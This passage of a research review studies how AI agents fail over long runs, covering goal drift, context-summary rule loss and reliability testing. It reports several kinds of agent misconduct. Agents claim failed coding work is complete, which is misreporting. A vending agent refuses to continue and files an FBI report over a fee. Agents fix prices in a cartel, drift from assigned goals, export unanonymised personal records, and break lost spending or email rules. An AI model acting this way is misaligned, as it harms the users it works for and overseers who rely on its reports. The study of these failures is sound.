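The later bugs were easier when the model started from the developers' code, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline. All seven models showed the same pattern. Keeping the conversation helped GPT-5.5 but made almost no difference on average. The decline was steeper when the scaffold summarised the record than when it kept the full text, which agrees with Mittal's warning about shortened histories.

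Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 48% of them, the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' code. Carry-over from earlier tasks probably caused somewhat fewer than 48% of the failures, because a model may by chance fix a bug on one attempt and fail on another.

When a failure caused by an earlier fix could be traced to a single file, the fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test relied on changes the agent hadn't made.

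The agent may not have done anything wrong there. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports, though they expect this to explain only a small share of the failures.

### Inherited failures or bad code?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran a similar comparison with stricter checks. Reviewers confirmed that every hidden test followed from the written instructions, and that later instructions did not depend on how the developers had solved earlier tasks. The experiment covered 100 sequences of three changes in 50 Python projects, with five coding systems and two language models. Agents started a new conversation for each change, so only the code carried over.

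Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier changes instead of the developers'. The gap grew to 14 points when all tests from earlier changes also had to pass. The table splits the second and third changes by whether the agent's code was already failing an earlier test when work on the change began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Cases | New and earlier tests all pass, from developers' code | New and earlier tests all pass, from agent's code |
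|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is partly a result of the scoring, which counted each old failure against the next change even though nobody had told the agents about these failures or asked for fixes. But the old failures also made the new work harder. When only the new task was scored, agents in the same 1,349 cases succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

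When the agent's earlier changes had passed every test, its own code was as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that building on the agent's code causes problems mainly because earlier tests were left failing, not because the code is harder to maintain. Their evidence is good for short sequences of small changes. The developers' median change was 17 lines long, so the result is weak evidence about a program that an agent has extended fifty times.

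*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. Across four benchmarks and four models, success on a second change fell more often when the first change came from an agent than when it came from a person. Standard measures of code quality explained little of the difference. The clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle change in behaviour. Both results could be right, because Pan and colleagues would count the code as sound if no existing test covered such a change, but the change could still cause the next task to fail.

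### Longer chains of work

The newest large test, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026), uses much bigger tasks. It gave nine models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with two to four hours for each request. In one project, the agent must update an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.1 to 5.5, one release at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing every request in 18.5% of its attempts at a project, although it passed 56.8% of the individual requests. For 38 of the 69 projects, no model completed every request.

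If Claude Opus 5.5's results on each request were independent, it would complete a typical eight-request project about 1% of the time. It does far better because its successes cluster in particular projects. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

That gap could come from building on broken code, but a mixture of easy and hard projects would produce almost the same numbers. Suppose 40% of runs pair a capable model with a manageable project, and the agent has a 75% chance of passing each request in those runs and a 5% chance in the rest. Even if the result of one request doesn't affect the next, agents will pass 69% of the requests that follow a success and 15% of those that follow a failure. Most of the benchmark's tests also recheck earlier features, so one defect can cause several requests to fail. Starting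 each request from a correct solution to the earlier ones would separate these causes, but *Multi-step SWE* leaves that experiment for future work.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents building on correct earlier work and agents building on their own, but its scoring makes the comparison difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of requests in the first condition and scored 44.0% in the second, where it got no credit for any request after its first failure. Under this rule, an agent that passed each of nine requests independently 78.9% of the time would average 37% on a single attempt. The benchmark counts the best of four attempts, which would raise this to about 74% if the attempts were independent, or leave it at 37% if the agent failed at the same points every time. The actual score lies between these figures, so it does not show how much harm the agent's own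 code did.

In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents' scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous work on seven open-source projects. The score combines how many new features work with how well old ones keep working. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but their new work broke old ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) likewise found, across 20 models, that agents had particular difficulty keeping existing features working.

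Such defects often go unnoticed. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of the requests they failed. For six of the nine models, the median failed request ended with more than an hour of the time limit unused. A user who trusted those reports would make the next request without knowing the program was already broken.

### What happens to the code itself

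Code can pass its tests and still become harder to read and extend. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured this by having 15 models build 36 programs from scratch and then extend them several times. At each stage, they calculated two quantities:

- **Erosion** is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. The complexity of each function is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines.
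- **Verbosity** is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches instead of splitting the function up. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. No model passed every test at every stage of any program.

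The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 public Python projects. Erosion also grew about five times as much per stage in the agents' programs as per sampled commit (one saved set of changes) in the public projects. That ratio is hard to interpret because a stage adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may fix a few lines in an old one.

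Messier code may not have caused the drop in success, since later stages may also have been harder. When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid common forms of bad code, the programs started out cleaner but generally deteriorated at about the same rate. The share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 points with this instruction, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that old failures matter more than style.

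### Networks that gradually stop learning

The agents described so far do not change their parameters (weights) while they work, so restoring the original files and clearing the record makes them as capable as they were at the start. An agent that keeps training on new tasks can deteriorate in ways that this reset does not repair.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can become worse at learning new tasks after training on many others. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then moved on to a new pair without a reset. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature*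 in 2024.

An agent that learns many tasks in a row without a reset can suffer "loss of plasticity", which means its network learns new tasks poorly, even if they are no harder than the first. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at old tasks while learning new ones.

The problem appeared with many network designs and training methods. Penalising large weights reduced it substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to them. Dohare and colleagues also proposed "continual backpropagation", which resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values after each example. This appeared to preserve the network's ability to learn indefinitely.

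*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations for the loss of plasticity based on "dormant" units and on changes in the curvature of the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks keep their plasticity if all their layers are linear. Such networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper looks for non-linear networks that learn in a similar way.

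If a robot trains every night on the day's work, loss of plasticity may explain why it learns new chores more slowly after a year. It cannot explain why a robot with fixed weights does worse in the evening than in the morning. To tell the two problems apart, an engineer can train the old network and a fresh one on the same new chore, using the same data and starting with a clean room. If only the old network learns the chore poorly, its weights are the cause.

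## When do long runs produce misbehaviour and not only mistakes?

Most of the failures described so far are mistakes, where the agent tries to do its job and gets something wrong. People who leave an agent alone for days also worry about misbehaviour. Suppose the ledger agent can now pay suppliers, but its instructions forbid paying any supplier who isn't on an approved list. On the third day, it pays one who isn't on the list.

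The agent may have become incoherent, so that its actions no longer serve any purpose. It may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, such as emptying the mailbox as fast as possible. Or the rule may have dropped out of the agent's record, so it still competently pursues the right goal but has no information about the list.

A lost rule is the easiest cause to check for, because a tester can read the agent's context to see whether the rule is there. If it is missing, restoring it should stop the payments. To tell incoherence from a wrong goal, the tester can copy the state of the ledger and rerun the third day twenty times. An incoherent agent will do something different on most runs, while an agent with a wrong goal will keep producing the same result and will look for another way to reach it if the tester blocks one.

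### Breakdowns in a simulated business

The best-known examples of incoherence come from a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and had them order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each task is easy. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent missed the fee ten days in a row. Most runs used around 25 million tokens. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes.

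Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, and the model sold nothing in at least one run.

Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have waited a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them for about 1,300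 messages. A few runs recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on a delivery email.

"Incoherent" describes some of this behaviour better than the rest. The agent's objection to the fee would have made sense if the business really had closed. The agent wrongly believed that it had, and acted fairly consistently on that belief, which its own earlier messages supported.

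Backlund and Petersson tested whether the breakdowns happened when the 30,000-token window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they concluded that a growing context could not be the whole explanation. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. The results for individual models are stronger evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and two other models stopped before theirs filled.

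Lost information is harder to rule out as a cause, since seven of the nine models stopped selling only after they had begun to lose old messages. However, the logs usually show a model misunderstanding a delivery rather than forgetting a fact, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer context window.

Newer models run the business much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs, which created both tests, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the models still have much room to improve even when they don't break down.

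Better models also misbehave in different ways. In a version where several agents compete, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Price-fixing is a competent way to pursue the agents' assigned goal of making money, so it is neither incoherence nor goal drift. It also began when the agents learned they would be competing, so there is no sign that the run's length caused it.

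### Agents that change goals

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal or rules given at the start of a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, gave the agent one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 steps, each representing one quarter of trading, the agent received news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors. These all favoured the other goal, but none ordered the agent to change. If it gave in, it received praise.

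The score compares each run with one that has no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_e is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, and φ_b is the same share without pressure. If the shares are 60% and 80%, drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

All four models drifted when the goal was stated plainly. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

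Agents had more trouble when they had to change course. In another test, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 steps. Agents usually drifted more by failing to sell the stocks they had bought for profit than by making new purchases.

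Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They see this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own record. But an agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools, and the scoring counts that as maximum drift. The random-string result therefore shows that a bad record can break an agent's behaviour, but not that it can give the agent a new goal.

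The agents' own statements are better evidence of a changed goal. In runs that combined the goal switch with pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a goal close to profit at the end of most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the earlier agent had also gone through a 32-step goal switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

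Some of this misbehaviour is closer to unfinished work than to pursuit of a wrong goal. After the goal switch, most models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini returned fully to the right goal once the instructions stated that its budget included stocks it already held.

The direction of drift matters too. In a hospital version, the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifts towards treating the sickest first is disobeying its instructions, but many people would prefer that behaviour.

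*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that models drift more easily towards values they already hold. Coding agents did 12 tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated login check to save time. A language-model judge looking only for deliberate violations found none at the start, but by step 9 it found one in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, there was little drift. But agents sometimes broke safety-related rules too. Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal records without anonymising them after comments said this would preserve useful data.

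The agents had also read more comments arguing against the rule by the ninth task than by the first, so the increase in violations doesn't show what would happen in a long run without those comments. Without them, violations rarely increased. Where they did, the judge found no sign of intent, so the agents may have broken the rule by mistake.

### Rules that disappear from the record

An agent can break a rule without being persuaded to if the rule is no longer in its context. Scaffolds summarise the agent's history to help it continue its task, and the summary may leave out a rule that is irrelevant to the next step.

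*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each run began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that required breaking the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the context had been summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. Chen used three language models to check whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summarised runs. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it survived, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where it was lost.

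A further test on GLM-5.1 suggests that the missing rule is the cause. The model never broke the rule when given a full record of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never once the rule was restored. The rate also depends on which model writes the summary. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

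Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit. They rose by 50 percentage points for these rules, but by only 6 for rules against things the models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing personal data. Rules in the system prompt were unaffected because the scaffold did not summarise the system prompt. Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

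*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real people working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule given in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

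A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. Chen's runs ended with a request for the forbidden action, and even models that had never received the rule complied with the request only 47% of the time. In other tasks, the agent may never have occasion to break the rule. Losing a rule is therefore most dangerous when someone later asks for what it forbids, or when breaking it is the easiest way to finish the task.

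Task scores are a poor warning of misbehaviour. Salle and colleagues found that summarising more often made no measurable difference to scores for the two models with the largest context windows, even though each extra summary could omit the rules.

Models can also break a rule that is still in the record. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend anything over $50. Eight turns later, it recommended $349 headphones. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of conversations lasting up to 50 turns, models followed rules less well as the conversation went on, even when given only one.

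Compliance with prohibitions seems to decline faster than compliance with requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this is mainly because an early prohibition competes with more and more later text for the model's attention. A requirement such as "end each reply with a reference number" may also persist because every correct reply contains an example of it, whereas obeying "never use bullet points" leaves no such example. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

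### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, the model correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

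By October 2025, OpenAI had retrained the model on sensitive conversations, begun sending some of these conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations. This overall score doesn't show how much reliability still falls between the tenth message and the two-hundredth. OpenAI also introduced these changes together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

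### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail on long tasks tend to fail in the same way each time. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Suppose the right closing balance is 1,000. If every run ends at 990, the average squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If half the runs end at 990 and half at 1,010, the average squared error is still 100, but all of it comes from variance. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

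For coding tasks, it recorded which automated tests the model's program passed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. The measure therefore depends on the mixture of tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of passing every test, its incoherence is 50%. If it always passes a third of the tests, always fails another third and has a 50% chance on the rest, its success rate is still 50% but its incoherence is only 17%.

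Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

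This still doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A model that is unsure between several answers may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which was the closest the study came to an experiment on length, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

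A more basic problem is that the measure compares separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent behaves consistently within one run. Suppose an investment agent pursues its assigned goal in half its runs and competently pursues the opposite goal in the other half. If 0 stands for the right goal and 1 for the opposite, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so half the error counts as incoherent even though every run was coherent. Menon and colleagues observed something similar when they reversed an agent's goal partway through a run. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, and some models did not make the same choice every time.

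Bias isn't a good measure of wrong goals either. A model that never learned some piece of chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time without having a wrong goal. After criticism of a blog post about the study, Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, said the team had revised the post to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not their number or the consistency of its successful runs.

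### Accidents or determined pursuit of a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues see their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The opposing argument is that an agent able to hold on to a good goal through interruptions and setbacks can do the same for a bad one. Developers are training this ability because agents need it to finish longer and longer jobs. Arike and colleagues make the related point that deception becomes more dangerous when a model can keep it up over a long time.

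The two views overlap. Hägele and colleagues accept that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because greater ability reduces the other errors but not that one. Suppose an agent fails at random in 10% of its runs and competently pursues a wrong goal in 0.1%. About 99% of its failures are then accidents. If developers make the random failures a hundred times rarer, the wrong goal accounts for half of all failures, even though the agent pursues it no more often than before. The runs with a wrong goal may also do more damage, because a more capable agent is more likely to achieve its goal, and many copies of it may make the same choice at once.

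So far, the evidence that agents break down in long runs is much stronger than the evidence that length alone gives them new goals. Where agents did change goals, someone had usually pressured them, changed their instructions or given them a record of another agent behaving badly. But most of the breakdowns occurred in models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have run the vending business for a simulated year. An agent working near the limit of its ability is still likely to fail by accident. On easier tasks, where accidents have become rare, a badly chosen reward or a missing rule may already be the greater danger.

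## How can failures at length be found before an agent is deployed?

If an agent stops following a payment rule on the third day of a job, an hour-long test will not reveal the failure. To catch it, a tester has to run the agent for at least as long as the job will last. The tester should also check whether length caused the failure, because longer tasks may be harder in other ways.

### Varying only the length

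Suppose a company wants its ledger agent to process 200 invoices between resets. A sound test could go as follows:

1. Draw every invoice at random from the same pool, so that the 150th is on average no harder to read than the fifth. Use the same model, tools and scaffold throughout.
2. Test jobs of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 invoices. The longest should go well past the intended job and, if anyone knows it, the training length.
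3. Repeat each job at least 30 times, starting with an empty ledger and a fresh record. (When the true success rate is 50%, even 30 runs leave an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way.)
4. Check every line of the ledger, and note where the first error occurred in each run.
5. Compare the share of error-free runs with the share that independent steps would predict.

If 90% of ten-invoice jobs are free of errors and each step fails independently, the share of error-free jobs should be 81% at 20 invoices, 66% at 40, 43% at 80 and 19% at 160. Suppose the agent matches these figures up to 80 invoices, but only 2% of its 160-invoice jobs are free of errors. Something new is going wrong after the 80th invoice, and the positions of the first errors will show roughly where. The tester can then look for what changed at that point, such as the scaffold making its first summary.

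Extrapolating from short tests, even cautiously, can greatly overestimate how often an agent will succeed on longer tasks. On Mittal's hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B was perfect at two and four links but succeeded only about one time in eight at sixteen. The perfect scores covered roughly 90 links in total, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.3% per link. Even at that rate, 59% of sixteen-link chains should have succeeded if the links were independent.

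### What HORIZON found

HORIZON, a benchmark Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, comes fairly close to this design. It covers browsing websites, running a computer by typed commands, querying databases, and moving objects with a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened the computer and database tasks by adding steps, such as one or two permission checks per level, and the web and robot tasks by joining several together. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on over 700 tasks.

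As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening on web and robot tasks, and later on computer and database tasks.

The sharp drop doesn't prove that agents have a breaking point, because a constant error rate per action could also produce it. HORIZON's levels count subtasks, and one level can add several actions, so success can fall sharply from one level to the next, as it can when disks are added in Tower of Hanoi. Differences in how many actions a level adds may also explain part of the gap between the four kinds of work.

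Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. They consider the last three in the table rare in short tasks.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change in its surroundings |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misreads part of it |
| False assumption | The agent acts on a guess it never checked |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before a transfer has finished |
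| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent overlooks a rule that is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on its own earlier mistake |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs has dropped out of its context |

("Catastrophic forgetting" here doesn't mean losing old skills during training.)

A language model assigned the categories, and one run could belong to several. The researchers checked the labels with kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On 40 failed runs, kappa was 0.84 between the model and one human annotator, but only 0.61 between two human annotators. So the model's labels closely match one person's, but another careful reader would label many of the runs differently.

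Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and memory problems account for a larger share of failures as tasks get longer. They argue that larger models alone will not solve this. That may be right, but their main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) tested agents on longer runs, which averaged more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens in the heaviest setting. Agents had to explore three environments and work out their hidden rules, and people scored much higher than they did. The paper traces eight types of error to gaps in basic abilities and to "in-context locking", in which an agent stays stuck on an approach from early in its record. A tester can try to tell these two causes apart by restarting a failed run with a fresh record, which might free a stuck agent but would not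 supply a missing ability.

### Four measures of reliability

An average success rate does not show whether an agent can repeat its successes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed retail customer-service tasks 61% of the time on a single attempt, but succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), so it could evidently do some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

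Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task and two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by estimated human time and proposed four measures:

- The reliability decay curve shows how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, for each range of task lengths.
- The variance amplification factor is the variance of the results on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones.
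- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. Each subtask has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completed. In one bug-fixing task, finding the cause earns 0.25 and a working fix earns another 0.35.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which the agent's tool calls become disorderly. Its basis is the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the last five calls that used tool i. A meltdown begins when H is high and has risen sharply over five steps.

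The average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The graceful degradation scores show that the decline depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
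| Processing documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The document scores hardly fell, probably because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to the number of steps it needs. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. The longer groups also contained different tasks from the shorter ones, so the study does not isolate the effect of length.

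Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if steps failed independently. Their clearest example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are treated as four times as long, its predicted success rate on them is 33%, but it achieved 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, including Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 63% against a predicted 30%. The multiplier of four is also a rough assumption. The study therefore doesn't establish that reliability falls faster than predicted for agents in general.

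The variance measure is also easy to misread. It was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest, so the study calls a high value a sign of capability and advises companies to look for it. Most of this pattern follows from the formula for the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest when the success rate p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of shorter tasks and 83.2% of longer ones, and those rates alone give a ratio of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. A model that succeeded on 99% of tasks at every length would be a much better choice, but its ratio would be 1.

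The meltdown measure detected meltdowns most often in the strongest models, in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to more ambitious strategies. Some of the detections may be false alarms, since an agent that finishes reading files and starts editing, testing and searching will also use a wider mix of tools. The measure also misses simple loops, because an agent that calls the same tool five times in a row has an entropy of zero. The study used a separate rule to detect these loops.

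In their pilot, three models ran on free accounts that reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones. This made the models' success rates look up to 15% better than they were. A tester should therefore count the missing runs at each length, and separately report the runs that hit a limit on time, tokens or steps.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) tested 15 models from a two-year period on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

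They measure consistency of outcome as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, even though every user would prefer it. This may partly explain why consistency lags behind accuracy. It may also help explain why small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, as Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports, though the researchers attribute this to large models knowing more ways to attempt a task.

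Most agents handled tool failures well, but some models' results changed a lot when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. A length test that uses a single wording could therefore give a misleading curve. Neither benchmark varied length while holding other factors fixed, so these results don't show how reliability changes over a longer run.

### How many clean steps are enough?

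If an agent completes n steps without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate per step is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" assumes that each step fails independently with the same probability q. The chance of n steps without an error is then (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Failure rate per step | Clean steps needed to show it is no higher | Chance that a 10,000-step task fails at that rate |
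|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1% |

To show that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 steps, a tester needs to see about 30,000 steps without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 steps to support the same claim. Even then, an agent that fails on 1 in 10,000 steps would fail most 10,000-step tasks, assuming it can't recover from a failure.

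The test steps also have to resemble the steps the agent will take once deployed. Three thousand ten-invoice jobs contain 30,000 invoices, but none is the 200th in its run, so these jobs can't reveal errors that appear only late in a long run. Errors may also cluster. If the agent always misreads certain suppliers' layouts, 30,000 invoices from 40 suppliers provide only about 40 independent chances to find the problem.

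Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft in constant flight. Aviation engineers also analyse how each part can fail and what the consequences would be, which is much harder to do for a neural network.

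### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting failures loses information, because a run that almost failed counts the same as one that was never at risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the near misses too, by estimating how likely a model was to give a harmful answer even if it never gave one. This is possible because a language model gives every possible answer a probability.

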